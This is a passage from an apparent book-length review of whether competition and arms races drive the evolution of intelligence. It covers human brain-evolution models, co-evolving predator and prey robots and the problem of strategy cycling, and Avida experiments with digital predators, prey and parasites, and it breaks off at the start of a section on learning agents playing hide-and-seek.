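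Markov and Markov simulated a similar process, which biologists call cultural drive, with competition included. Groups divide a fixed supply of food in proportion to their hunting effort. If there are 3,000 units of food and two groups make efforts of 2,000 and 4,000, they receive 1,000 and 2,000 units. Members then divide their group's share according to their skill at tricking each other. Memory is limited, so learning more tricks leaves less room for hunting skills.

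In this simulation, runaway brain growth was more likely when some learned skills helped individuals and others helped the group, and it occurred under various levels of competition between groups. Cultural drive does not need an opponent in principle. But the simulated food supply was fixed, so once food ran short, hunters could gain only at the expense of other groups.

One model can count as evidence for both rivalry and culture. Gavrilets and Vose presented their simulation of males learning strategies from each other as a test of Machiavellian intelligence. Markov and Markov classify it as cultural drive, because learning became more useful as there were more strategies to learn. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the males were learning how to beat each other.

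In *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021) tried to distinguish between the two explanations by testing 280 children aged about three to seven in Vancouver. Each child watched two adults play a game. One adult tapped and rearranged four stickers, then divided them between two baskets, and the other chose a basket. The child then took the first adult's place against the same opponent. Children could use what they had seen to win more stickers, or they could copy the first adult.

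The children mostly copied, even after four rounds and sometimes when it lost them stickers. Children who were better at working out what others think copied fewer of the pointless actions, but were no better at exploiting their opponent. This suggests that young children use mind-reading more for learning than for outwitting people. The result is weaker evidence about evolution, because adults may have gained more from outwitting each other, and these children all lived in one modern city.

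### What fossils could separate

| Explanation | What it assumes at the outset | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Competing coalitions | Other people matter more than outside dangers | Brain growth after or alongside ecological dominance, strongest in rich and crowded places |
| Getting food | Skills bring in energy, and rivals affect only the food supply | Brain growth where food is hard to obtain |
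| Culture | Larger brains hold more useful knowledge, and others can copy it | Brain growth alongside accumulating techniques and longer childhoods |

The evidence on harsh environments is mixed. Flinn and colleagues found no obvious link between climate and brain size in fossils, and noted that major innovations appeared first in Africa, much of which had relatively rich and stable environments. But the energy model best matches Neanderthals and Asian *Homo erectus* when 80% of challenges are solitary. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles think this could fit Eurasia's strong seasons, though they know of no direct evidence of how these species divided their time.

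Studies of stone tools suggest that techniques began to accumulate over generations only after *Homo erectus* had evolved. If ecological dominance also came that late, neither competition nor culture can easily explain how brains grew from about 450 to 1,000 cubic centimetres. The energy model can produce a brain the size of *Homo erectus*'s without the learning conditions that might represent culture, so food may explain the early growth better than the later growth. Evidence that dominance or accumulating culture began earlier would weaken this argument.

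Defenders of competition reply that food cannot explain why humans are unique, because many other animals hunt, live on savannas and survived the same changes in climate. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) also calls the evidence for ecological causes relatively weak, and reports that population density matters much more for the size of the human braincase than climate or parasites do. However, dense populations bring more people to learn from as well as more rivals.

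Another reply is that food allowed brains to grow but was not the reason they grew. Dunbar and Shultz take this view of most ecological variables in primates. The energy model cannot settle whether the reply is right, because it assumes that the brain's benefit comes from the energy its skills obtain.

Crespi and colleagues have since revised Alexander's account to give cooperation and culture a larger role. They propose that early human ancestors lived in small groups whose members moved freely between camps, so both useful techniques and social tactics could spread. Their version covers arms races as well as any social feedback in which two traits reinforce each other. This breadth makes the account easier to reconcile with the evidence for culture, but it also makes it harder to test whether rivals were necessary. Human evolution happened only once, and nobody can repeat it without rivals.

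## Evolved predator and prey robots and the problem of cycling

Researchers can rerun evolution on a computer as often as they like, with or without an opponent that also evolves. They use an evolutionary algorithm, a program that starts with a population of random candidates, scores each one at a task, discards the worst and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest. Some algorithms also combine parts of two parents. After many rounds, the population usually gets better at the scored task. Competitive co-evolution usually involves two such populations, and a candidate's score depends on how well it does against candidates from the other.

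### Harder tests and a contest over a cube

*Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) reports an early success in evolving sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps for putting a list in order. Each step compares the items in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The fewer comparisons a network needs, the better. For lists of 16 items, researchers had reduced the number from 65 in 1962 to 63, then 62, and then 60 in 1969.

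Hillis first evolved 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations and scored each by how many sample lists it sorted correctly. The best network needed 65 comparisons. Evolution had reached fairly good networks that no small change would improve. Almost every network could also now sort most of the sample lists, so those lists no longer separated good networks from better ones.

He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 lists and scored a point for every list that the network failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it spread, and networks without the flaw gained an advantage. The best network now needed 61 comparisons, one more than the best that people had designed. Hillis had started the population with 32 comparisons that most of the best known networks share, so evolution did not have to find all 61.

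Hillis also tried changing the tests over time, or from place to place, without letting them evolve. He described only the evolving tests in detail, because they gave the most interesting results. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement from 65 to 61 came from tests adapting to the networks and how much from tests merely changing.

Anyone can check a sorting network against an outside standard by counting its comparisons and testing whether it sorts every list. Fights have no such standard. In 1994 Karl Sims, who worked on computer graphics, evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, whose bodies and control systems evolved together. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to get hold of it. Each one's score was

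score = 1 + (rival's distance from the cube − own distance) / (sum of both distances)

If a creature finished one unit from the cube and its rival finished three units away, the creature scored 1 + 2/4 = 1.5 and the rival scored 0.5. Creatures could therefore raise their scores by keeping a rival away as well as by reaching the cube themselves. Some pushed their opponents aside, some covered the cube, and some knocked it away and followed it.

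Most of Sims's creatures did the same thing whatever their opponent did, but a few used light sensors to follow the cube. When Sims matched the best creatures from different runs, one of these trackers came a very close second to a creature with a fast fixed routine, which swept the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. Sims suspected that populations adapt over generations more easily than they produce adaptable individuals, and that creatures might need more flexibility if they faced many kinds of opponent. He had no overall measure of success and judged the runs partly by how interesting they looked.

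### A predator with a camera and a faster prey

Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, measured progress more systematically. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) includes their experiment among the field's most important. They used simulated versions of the Khepera, a small wheeled laboratory robot. The predator could see further, but the prey could move twice as fast.

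| | Predator | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Top wheel speed | 80 mm per second | 160 mm per second |
| Camera | 36° field of view | None |
| Infrared sensors, with a range of 3–4 cm | Eight | Eight |
| Numbers in the controller that could evolve | 32 | 22 |

The controllers were tiny neural networks with one output neuron for each wheel. Each neuron received signals from all the sensors and from the previous outputs of both neurons. The predator's network therefore had 26 connections from sensors and four from outputs. Each neuron also had a threshold that could evolve.

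Each population contained 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations. Each robot played ten matches against the best opponents of the previous ten generations. Matches took place in a walled square 47 cm across and lasted up to 50 seconds. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey and 0 otherwise, and the prey scored the reverse. The 20 best robots in each population then had five offspring each, with random mutations. Nolfi and Floreano ran the whole process ten times.

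They also repeated this basic version with real robots, and neither performance nor the course of evolution differed significantly from the simulation. Some strategies from the simulation never appeared in the real robots, because the real sensors were noisier and fragile strategies failed. Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, describe a variety of efficient chases and escapes that evolved within a few generations.

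But the robots did not keep their good strategies. Some predators chased the prey, while others stayed in roughly the same place, watched the prey and attacked only when it was in a good position. Some prey kept still near a wall until something came close, while others raced around the arena. These strategies formed a loop:

- Chasing beats prey that keep still.
- Racing around beats chasers, because the prey are faster.
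- Waiting beats prey that race around, because they sooner or later come within reach.
- Keeping still beats predators that wait, because neither robot approaches the other.

Once the prey keep still, chasing works again and the cycle can restart. In the best of the ten runs, racing prey first appeared in generation 21, disappeared 15 generations later, and came back in generations 58 and 98. Waiting predators appeared in generation 10, gave way to chasers 28 generations later, and returned in generation 57. The prey usually changed strategy first, which forced the predators to change theirs.

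The prey also found a compromise. They circled slowly and raced away when they detected a predator. In principle this could beat both chasers and waiters, but the prey had no sensors facing rear-left or rear-right, so they often noticed a predator too late.

### Beating the last champion without getting better

Rock-paper-scissors shows how each new champion in a population can beat the last one without the population improving overall. Paper replaces rock as champion, scissors replace paper, and rock replaces scissors. But if a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, every strategy averages (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5 when it plays all three, including itself.

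On a true ladder, the second strategy beats the first, and the third beats both. If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and a strategy scores 0.5 against itself, the first averages (0.5 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.17, the second (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5, and the third (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83. Matches between each champion and its predecessor would show an unbroken series of wins whether the strategies formed a ladder or a cycle. The averages differ between the two because they also include older opponents.

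As with living predators and prey, scores during the race do not show whether either side has improved. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations, much like the tests with water fleas and parasites from different layers of mud. These matches can reveal historical progress, meaning improvement against past opponents, but not whether the individual would do well against opponents its ancestors never met.

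Nolfi and Floreano therefore matched the best robot of each generation with the best opponents of all generations. They called this a Master Tournament, and with 100 generations it needed 10,000 matches per run. In an ideal arms race, predators would beat all earlier prey and lose to all later prey. In the basic experiment, even in the best run, the predators' results against earlier and later prey did not differ significantly. Periods of improvement ended in sudden drops, and the robots' average performance over the ten runs did not rise in 100 generations.

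Even later opponents are not a fully independent test, because they descend from opponents that the robot's lineage helped to shape. In 2009 Thomas Miconi proposed using opponents from a separate run of the experiment, which gives better evidence of global progress. Researchers can also look for loops directly by counting cases in which one competitor beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. A later study did this with programs that fight in the game Core War.

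### Opponents that are too strong and rivals that settle

An arms race between evolving programs can also fail when one side gets too far ahead. If all 100 predators lose all their matches, they all score 0, and the 20 that reproduce are no better than a random sample. The same happens if they all win. Researchers call this disengagement. In McLean and colleagues' model of running speeds, selection on both species similarly weakened once one was much faster. In one of Sims's runs, one population evolved a good strategy early and the other never evolved an effective response.

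One remedy is to stop rewarding complete victory. In Hillis's experiment, a parasite did best if its network failed every test, but networks cannot improve against a parasite that none of them can beat. Later experiments with sorting networks suggest that favouring parasites that beat many networks, but not all, can help.

Two sides can also settle into a mediocre stalemate, a problem that Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack described in 1998. For example, two game-playing programs might both get a reasonable score from an early draw. Any new attack is clumsy at first and usually loses. Selection still works, but it removes these attacks before they can improve, so neither program learns to play well. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) still treats the balance between these two failures as a key difficulty, and tries to keep the race going by evolving a wide range of solutions on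 both sides.

### Testing against old opponents

The most direct way to discourage cycling is to keep testing new individuals against old opponents. In 1997 Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed saving the best individual of every generation in a "hall of fame" for this purpose. A strategy that beats current opponents but loses to most earlier ones is then unlikely to spread.

Nolfi and Floreano tried this by drawing each robot's ten opponents at random from all earlier generations. The same kinds of strategy evolved, but they lasted longer and had time to improve. Performance in the Master Tournament now rose steadily and came close to the maximum. When they matched champions from this experiment against champions from the basic one, the hall of fame champions tended to be better, but by less than the Master Tournament results had suggested. The tournament may have overstated their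 ability because they had trained against many of the opponents in it.

The prey's senses also mattered. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a 240° field of view, both sides improved over the generations without any hall of fame. Their explanation is that prey with poor senses could improve a strategy only up to a point before switching to another became better, while prey that could see the predator coming could keep improving the same one. This supports the idea that better information can prolong an arms race, although the camera came from the researchers and not from the race itself.

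With the camera, the hall of fame no longer helped, and robots that evolved without the hall of fame tended to do better, although the results varied widely between runs. As the hall of fame grows, present opponents have less influence on selection. By generation 100, a random sample of ten past champions includes on average only one from the last ten generations, so selection mostly favours robots that can beat opponents that no longer evolve. The hall of fame is also biologically implausible, since living prey rarely face their ancestors' predators.

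A more varied environment helped less. Nolfi and Floreano held each robot's matches in five arenas with different sizes and obstacles. They reasoned that a skill such as avoiding obstacles stays useful whatever the opponent does, so evolution would be less likely to discard it. Some runs showed lasting progress, but the average rose only slightly and only for about 20 generations.

Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen suggested in 2004 that the controllers should be able to grow. Their neural networks started small, and mutations could add neurons and connections. A network could then build a new response on an old one, whereas a network of fixed size may have to overwrite the old one. In simulated duels between robots, growing networks evolved more sophisticated strategies than networks with a fixed structure.

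### Evolving one side alone

Even if an arms race improves both sides, it may not have been necessary. Nolfi and Floreano took the best prey from their experiments, stopped it from evolving, and evolved new predators against it from scratch. They did the same with the best predators and new prey. In the experiments described so far, the newcomers soon won almost every match. A specialist could easily beat even robots that had become better at beating many opponents.

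They found an exception only after changing the robots again. Each robot now carried a lamp and could sense the other's light, and the arena contained 13 obstacles. Most of the prey waited until the predator was about 10 cm away and then fled, so the predator had to follow a faster robot. In eight of ten runs, the best predators that evolved from scratch caught this prey less than 15% of the time. Predators that had co-evolved with the prey caught the best prey at least 25% of the time in nine of ten runs.

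The newcomers failed because the first random predators almost never caught anything, so selection had too few successes to favor. Co-evolution avoids this problem by starting both sides with easy opponents. But prey that evolved from scratch still learned to escape the best co-evolved predators. An arms race can therefore help evolution reach a skill that is otherwise too difficult, but that skill may not work against every opponent.

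Nolfi and Floreano suggested that in some contests no strategy works against every opponent. Hillis's contest did have such a strategy, because a network that sorts every list defeats every parasite, but a chase may not. If it doesn't, cycling is not a failure of evolution, because the best available reply depends on what the opponent is doing.

Cycling might then favour learning. A lineage that keeps switching between two strategies benefits from switching quickly, and an individual that can switch during its own life is faster still. In this way, an arms race without global progress could lead to something closer to intelligence. Nolfi and Floreano offered this as a hypothesis, since their robots could not change during or between matches. Floreano and colleagues also tried robots whose controllers changed during their lifetimes.

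In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) evolved teams of programs that attack or defend a simulated computer network. When both sides evolved, their performance fluctuated, and each side peaked lower than when it evolved alone against a fixed opponent. The lower peaks may only mean that the opponents were harder to beat, because scores against an improving opponent are not comparable with scores against a fixed one. Each population also had only ten members.

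### Filtering out opportunistic changes

Most early experiments with robots lasted at most a few hundred generations. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, continued for 150,000 and tried to remove what they call opportunistic changes, which help against present opponents but hurt against others. Their algorithm keeps 80 predators and 80 prey, and works in phases:

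1. It sorts one population, say the prey, into groups according to which predators they do well against, and picks ten strong prey from different groups.
2. It picks the predators that do best against these ten prey.
3. For 100 generations, it evolves the chosen predators against the chosen prey. Each predator has one mutated offspring at a time, which replaces it if it does at least as well.
4. It tests the evolved predators and the original 80 against all 80 prey, and keeps the best 80 predators.

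After five such phases, the prey evolve and the predators stay fixed. The fourth step filters out predators that improve only against the prey they trained on. If a mutation raises a predator's average score from 0.5 to 0.7 against those ten prey but lowers it to 0.4 against the other 70, its new average is (10 × 0.7 + 70 × 0.4) / 80 ≈ 0.44. It then ranks below a predator that still scores 0.5 against everyone. The real ranking also gives more weight to results against strong opponents. Machine learning researchers similarly test a program on examples kept out of its training.

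The simulated robots were larger than Kheperas and had cameras that could see in all directions. Simione and Nolfi made the predators slightly slower than the prey so that neither side would always win. A predator scored higher the sooner it caught its prey.

By generation 150,000, predators scored about 0.25 against prey from their own time but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Prey scored about 0.75 against predators from their own time and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000. Later robots also did better than their ancestors against opponents from the end of the experiment, which none of them had met. By this measure, global progress continued until about generation 80,000 in predators and 120,000 in prey.

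In a control experiment, all the robots evolved against all their opponents, without a filter, and made essentially no historical or global progress. Facing many opponents was therefore not enough. The main algorithm may have done better because it kept some opponents out of training, but it also held one side fixed while the other evolved, which gave robots more time to improve against the same opponents.

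Simione and Nolfi tried two further changes. When they removed the steps that chose varied opponents and gave extra weight to strong ones, the robots still made lasting progress, but the final robots were worse. Adding an obstacle that a robot could hide behind made little difference to progress. This gives little support to the earlier idea that a richer environment prevents cycling, although one obstacle is a small change.

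Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared a revised version of this filter with three methods that store past opponents. They ran each method ten times and gave all four the same amount of computation. They then matched the best predators from each of the 40 runs with the best prey from each run.

| Method | Average predator score | Average prey score |
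|---|---|---|
| Archive of the best robots from every generation | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Limited archive that removes weaker opponents | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Shared archive filled by ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Filter against opportunistic changes | 0.57 | 0.72 |

All four methods produced global progress in the long run, but only the filter did so in every phase of evolution, while the other three sometimes went backwards. The filter's advantage over each of them was statistically significant for both predators and prey, but the difference between the first two archives was not.

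The simple archive also did better than the 1998 experiments might suggest. Nolfi and Pagliuca used controllers with memory and a newer evolutionary algorithm, which tends to keep moving in directions that worked against earlier opponents. Either could have helped. They did not test a version with neither an archive nor a filter, so the comparison cannot show how much cycling would have remained without them.

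Even the best robots had weaknesses. One predator evolved with the filter caught most prey, but a particular prey could make it spin harmlessly on the spot by moving back and forth. Nolfi and Pagliuca leave open whether progress could continue indefinitely and whether the results apply to other contests.

Other researchers are still working on cycling. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes the problem largely to the lack of a stable opponent against which to measure progress, and proposes one that also improves over time. The opponent has to improve because a fixed one would eventually become too easy, but if it changed every generation, it would no longer be a stable measure of progress.

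### Whether better hunters behave in more complex ways

Simione and Nolfi also measured the complexity of the robots' behaviour as the average change in their forward speed and turning from one moment to the next. A predator that repeatedly reverses to block the prey's escape scores higher than one that drives in a smooth circle. Behaviour became more complex until about generation 90,000 with the filter, but its complexity did not change significantly without it. Robots from later generations performed better and also tended to behave in more complex ways.

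But some improvements left behaviour as complex as before, and others made it simpler. Complexity rose overall because improvements that increased it were more common. The prey kept improving until about generation 120,000, some 30,000 generations after the last clear rise in complexity.

The measure is a weak sign of intelligence, because a robot that moves at random would also score high. Simione and Nolfi's descriptions are more informative. They report robots that combined information over time, anticipated their opponents, and chose whether to flee forwards or backwards. However, nobody tested these robots on anything but the chase, so it is unclear whether any of these abilities would transfer to other tasks.

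Each robot's controller also had 25 sensory neurons and ten internal neurons throughout evolution, and having them did not reduce the robot's score. Evolution could improve how the robots used their sensors and memory, but the experiment could not test whether an arms race would make sensors or memory worth acquiring.

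## Digital organisms evolved with and without predators

Researchers have used Avida, a program for studying evolution, to evolve prey with and without predators. This is the most direct simulated test of Dawkins's idea about arms races between predators and prey. Unlike Simione and Nolfi's robots, organisms in Avida can start out blind, and looking around takes time they could spend feeding.

### Programs that copy themselves

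Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) explain how it works in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Each organism is a small computer program whose genome is its list of instructions. The program runs on its own simulated processor and copies itself, sometimes with random errors. Most errors are harmful, but a few help a program reproduce faster, and its descendants become more common.

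Nolfi and Floreano scored their robots and picked the parents, but nobody does this with these organisms, and no rule rewards intelligence. Copying alone does not favour intelligence. In Tierra, an earlier system by Thomas Ray, programs gained an advantage only by copying themselves quickly, and their genomes became steadily shorter. Some programs dropped their own copying instructions and ran their neighbours' instead. Avida's users can give organisms other tasks, such as finding food.

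### Hunters on a grid

Aaron Wagner, Luis Zaman, Ian Dworkin and Charles Ofria added hunting in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*. They posted the study in 2013, and a peer-reviewed version became a chapter of *Evolution in Action* (2020), edited by Banzhaf, Cheng and colleagues. The organisms lived on a grid of 251 by 251 cells. Each cell held up to one unit of food, which took 100 time steps to grow back. Prey had to eat ten units before they could reproduce.

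Each population began with nine identical prey that wandered at random and tried to eat wherever they were. In some treatments, mutations could add an instruction to attack, and any organism that made a kill with it became a predator. A predator received a tenth of the food its victim had eaten, so it needed about ten well-fed victims to reproduce.

Organisms could look up to ten cells ahead, but not behind them. A program could specify what to look for, such as food or predators, and each look returned eight numbers, including the distance to the object. These numbers were useless until the genome evolved instructions that used them. The researchers had designed the sensors, so organisms could evolve to use sight without evolving eyes.

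The experiment had 30 populations in each treatment and ran for two million time steps, or about 19,500 generations of prey. Wagner and colleagues defined behavioural intelligence as the share of an organism's executed instructions that used information from its sensors. If an organism executes 100 instructions and nine of them use a number from its sensors, for example to decide whether to turn, it scores 0.09.

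| At the end of the experiment | Prey evolved with predators | Prey evolved without predators |
|---|---|---|
| Share of instructions that read the sensors | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| Share that used sensed information | 0.094 | 0.050 |
| Fitness lost when blinded to food | 9.8% | No clear loss |
| Median wins in 30 contests without predators | 23.5 | 7 |

The predators evolved to use sensed information earlier and more often than their prey did. A likely reason is that predators have to find something that moves, whereas prey can feed fairly well by wandering across a grid full of food.

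Obstacles had no detectable effect on the prey's intelligence. The researchers tried 25 pairs of barriers, with lengths from 5 to 20 cells, and only the presence of predators made a difference. This suggests that opponents mattered more than surroundings. But the barriers never moved or killed anything, so they are a poor substitute for all the physical problems an animal might face.

Both predators and prey also improved. In time-shift tests, Wagner and colleagues took predators from the middle of each run and released them with prey from different stages of the same run. The predators made 0.937 successful attacks per 1,000 instructions against the earliest prey sampled and 0.636 against the final prey, a fall of about a third. They did worst against the final prey, whereas they should have done worst against prey from about the middle of the run if prey had only been adapting to the predators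 of their own time. Predators from later stages also caught more of the prey from the middle, which shows that the predators were evolving too, as the pike cichlids in the guppy experiments could not.

These tests matched predators and prey only within the same run, so the prey's improvement might not extend to predators with a different history.

### Better foraging

Wagner and colleagues expected prey that evolved to watch for predators would also use their sensors to find food. To test this, they moved prey to worlds without predators and altered the sensors so that they never detected food. Co-evolved prey from early in the experiment lost about 1% of their fitness, measured as food eaten over a lifetime divided by the time needed to reproduce, while those from the end lost 9.8%. Prey that had evolved without predators did about as well with the altered sensors as with normal ones.

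The researchers then put each co-evolved prey population into a world without predators, together with each population that had evolved alone. After 200 generations, descendants of the co-evolved prey were usually in the majority, even though their competitors had evolved in a world without predators for two million time steps. The co-evolved prey's advantage was larger when food grew back at a quarter of the usual rate, which neither population had experienced before.

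Prey that evolved under predation did better at a task with no predators in it, which is evidence of transfer. Wagner and colleagues think that evolution reused parts of a routine for noticing and fleeing predators in a routine for noticing and approaching food. A further experiment suggests that evolving to find food may also help prey avoid predators. Predators made 0.144 successful attacks per 1,000 instructions on prey that had evolved with food to find, compared with 0.175 on prey that had gained food just by moving. The researchers advise caution about this result because they had to change the environment substantially to obtain it.

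But finding food was not a new task for the co-evolved prey, which had needed to eat throughout the experiment. Predators also made it more urgent to eat quickly, because a failed attack took a tenth of its target's stored food, and prey that fed slowly were more likely to die before reproducing. Predation could therefore have selected for better foraging directly, even if the prey used no part of their escape routine to forage. Contests in a maze or another task new to both groups would be a stricter test of transfer.

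### Strategy chases

The prey's use of sensed information hardly changed during the second quarter of the experiment, but predators caught them less and less. The prey were improving without becoming more intelligent by the researchers' measure. Wagner and colleagues explain this with the example of a grey moth. A moth that prefers to rest on grey trees is safer than one that prefers black trees, though its behaviour is no more complex.

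In a process called a strategy chase, prey try different strategies of about the same complexity, and some work better than others against the current predators. A prey animal might zigzag, hide or stop suddenly, and none of these has to be an extreme version of another.

To follow these changes, the researchers recorded how often the organisms in each population moved and turned. They plotted the two averages as a point every 1,000 time steps and added up the distances between successive points. The median total was 11,222 for prey that evolved with predators, 6,399 for prey that evolved alone, and 74,243 for predators. In 27 of the 30 co-evolved populations, the prey ended up in a region of frequent movement that no population without predators ever reached.

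However, the prey ended the experiment moving less than they had at their peak. When the researchers removed the predators, prey from early in the experiment moved about 15% less and prey from the end about 21% less, but both estimates were too uncertain to show a trend.

The map is a crude record of behaviour. It counts moves and turns but ignores their order, so a zigzag and a circle could appear at the same point. Its distances also include random fluctuations, which may be larger in organisms that move more. The falling attack rates are better evidence that the new strategies were improvements.

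A strategy chase can still be an arms race if each side's improvement selects for improvement in the other. Unlike in a race over running speed, no single trait has to keep increasing. The experiment also showed some escalation, since both predators and prey used more sensed information at the end than at the start.

### What a 9% share means

A generation of prey lasted about 102 time steps, and an organism executed about 30 instructions in each, or roughly 3,000 per generation. For prey evolved with predators, a share of 0.094 means that about 290 of these instructions used sensed information, compared with about 150 for prey evolved without predators.

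Co-evolved prey executed 3.5 instructions that used sensed information for every one that read the sensors (0.094 / 0.027), compared with 3.3 for prey that evolved alone (0.050 / 0.015). By this rough calculation, predators made prey read their sensors more often, but the prey did about as much with each reading, so the extra 140 instructions do not necessarily mean more elaborate thinking.

The measure also counts instructions that do nothing useful. Prey that evolved alone scored 0.050, but their fitness did not fall detectably when the researchers hid the food. They may have used their sensors for something else, such as detecting the edge of the grid, or some of the counted instructions may have been useless. The 9.8% loss of fitness in blinded co-evolved prey is more informative because it shows that their behaviour depended on what they saw.

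The 9% score does not measure the prey's general intelligence, since a simple reflex that runs constantly could score higher. Wagner and colleagues describe predators that picked out a single prey organism, turned towards it and chased it, while prey fed and avoided the predators. This behaviour is flexible, but it could consist of a few reflexes. Avida can produce abilities that are easier to identify, such as the distance-measuring behaviour in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*. Analysing the prey's programs in the same detail would reveal more about their intelligence than a percentage does.

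### Predators that cannot evolve

Wagner and colleagues varied the presence of predators and obstacles, but they had no treatment in which predators hunted without evolving. The higher intelligence could therefore be a response to being hunted, whether or not the predators evolved. The time-shift tests do not settle this, because they show that both sides changed but not that each changed because of the other. The researchers acknowledge that they had not examined how reciprocal the process was.

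Prey can improve against predators that never change. In *Boids of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), simulated flocks of prey faced predators with one of four fixed hunting strategies. Over 30 generations, the prey evolved ways of moving that let more of them survive. The simulation evolved six numbers that controlled movement, so it does not show whether fixed predators would also have favoured greater use of the senses.

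Another Avida study did use predators that could not evolve, but for a different purpose. In *The Roles of Standing Genetic Variation and Evolutionary History*, O'Donnell, Parigi and colleagues (2014) first evolved prey with and without evolving predators. They then exposed both kinds of prey to the same 209 unchanging predators for about 500 generations and had the populations compete. The populations that had first evolved with predators almost always won.

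This suggests that evolving with one set of predators prepares prey for others. However, O'Donnell and colleagues took all the prey with a history of predation from one original population, and all the prey without such a history from another. Some of the difference could therefore come from peculiarities of those two populations. All the prey with a history of predation had also faced evolving predators, so the study could not compare them with prey that had a history of facing predators that did not evolve.

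The missing control would not be hard to add, because Wagner and colleagues saved each population's genomes every 50,000 time steps. They could release saved predators among new prey, stop the predators from evolving, and see whether the prey still reached a score of about 0.094.

### Hosts and parasites

Luis Zaman and Charles Ofria, who had worked on the predator experiment, used controls of this kind in a later study of parasites. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) evolved digital hosts that obtained resources by performing logic functions on pairs of binary numbers. The hosts had one basic operation, NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Programs can build every other logic function from it. The complexity of a function is the smallest number of NANDs it needs: one for NOT, two for AND,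 three for OR, and five for EQU, which tests whether two inputs are equal. Even the shortest program for EQU needs nearly 20 precisely coordinated instructions.

Hosts could live by performing any of nine functions, with no extra reward for harder ones. A parasite could infect a host if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time. At the start, all hosts and parasites could perform only NOT. After 500,000 time steps, EQU had evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them.

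A more complex function did not in itself protect a host better. A parasite that performed only EQU could infect a host that used EQU, but not one that used NOT. Hosts could therefore have cycled between two simple functions forever. Zaman and colleagues explain the rise in complexity by what they call the parasites' memory. Suppose hosts escape from parasites that perform NOT by switching to NAND. Parasites that perform both then spread, so returning to NOT no longer helps, and the hosts need a function more complex than either to escape again. Parasites often evolved to perform four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. This memory works much like the hall of fame in the robot experiments, except that the parasites themselves carry the record of past opponents.

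The researchers tested this explanation by changing how the parasites evolved:

| Parasites | Complexity of the hosts' functions |
|---|---|
| Evolve together with the hosts | Highest |
| Removed halfway through | Lower, but above hosts that never had parasites |
| Frozen: a varied set from halfway through an earlier run, with no further evolution | Lower, but above hosts without parasites |
| Replayed: change as they did in an earlier run, whatever the hosts now do | Lower, but above hosts without parasites |
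| One mutant host against one mutant parasite, in turn, for 50 rounds | No higher than without parasites |

A varied set of parasites increased host complexity even when it could not respond to the hosts, but parasites that could respond increased it more. The predator experiment lacked this comparison. However, the replayed parasites died out in 30 runs, compared with 12 when parasites co-evolved, so some hosts in the replay treatment spent part of the experiment without parasites. This may have lowered their complexity. The comparison with frozen parasites is more convincing because they died out in only three of 49 runs.

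The duels between single mutants most resemble a simple arms race, in which each adaptation meets one counter-adaptation, but they produced no extra complexity. Each round kept only the latest host and the latest parasite, so a parasite gained little from still being able to infect older hosts. If predators work the same way, cheetahs that hunt several kinds of gazelle might drive more complex evolution than cheetahs that hunt one, but the experiment did not include predators.

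The rise in complexity also had a limit. When the researchers started with hosts that could perform only EQU, the hosts soon switched to simpler functions. Their average complexity settled at about the same level as in populations that had started with NOT, which was still well above the level in hosts without parasites.

Parasites also made it easier for hosts to evolve. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. Some difference remained when Zaman and colleagues compared hosts that performed exactly the same functions. A lineage that can switch functions with one mutation escapes its parasites sooner, although each host still performs the function it inherited.

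The hosts are not intelligent in the sense used for the prey, because they do not detect parasites or change their behaviour when one is near. The parasite study provides good evidence that reciprocal adaptation can produce complex traits. The predator study provides weaker evidence about causes, but it measures something closer to intelligence.

EQU can also evolve without parasites. In an earlier Avida experiment that Zaman and colleagues cite, 23 of 50 populations evolved it because the researchers rewarded all the simpler functions and gave larger rewards for harder ones. The two experiments differed in other ways, so 23 and 17 are not directly comparable. The parasites, however, pushed hosts toward harder functions without anyone having to choose the rewards.

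## Learning agents that play hide-and-seek

Avida's organisms and the Khepera robots improved through mutation and selection. Agents can also improve through reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts one agent according to the rewards it receives. The agent is usually a neural network that starts with random connections and plays a game many times. After each batch of games, or episodes, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others.

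Learning agents differ from evolving animals in several ways. They do not reproduce or die, and changes to their networks depend on what they did, whereas mutations are random. Designers decide what counts as success, while in Avida success meant leaving descendants. Like the controllers of Simione and Nolfi's robots, the networks usually have a fixed size, and the agents need no energy to maintain their neurons. But training resembles evolution in that small changes build up over millions of games. After training, an agent can adjust to its opponent only through what it remembers during a game.

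### Tasks that opponents set for each other

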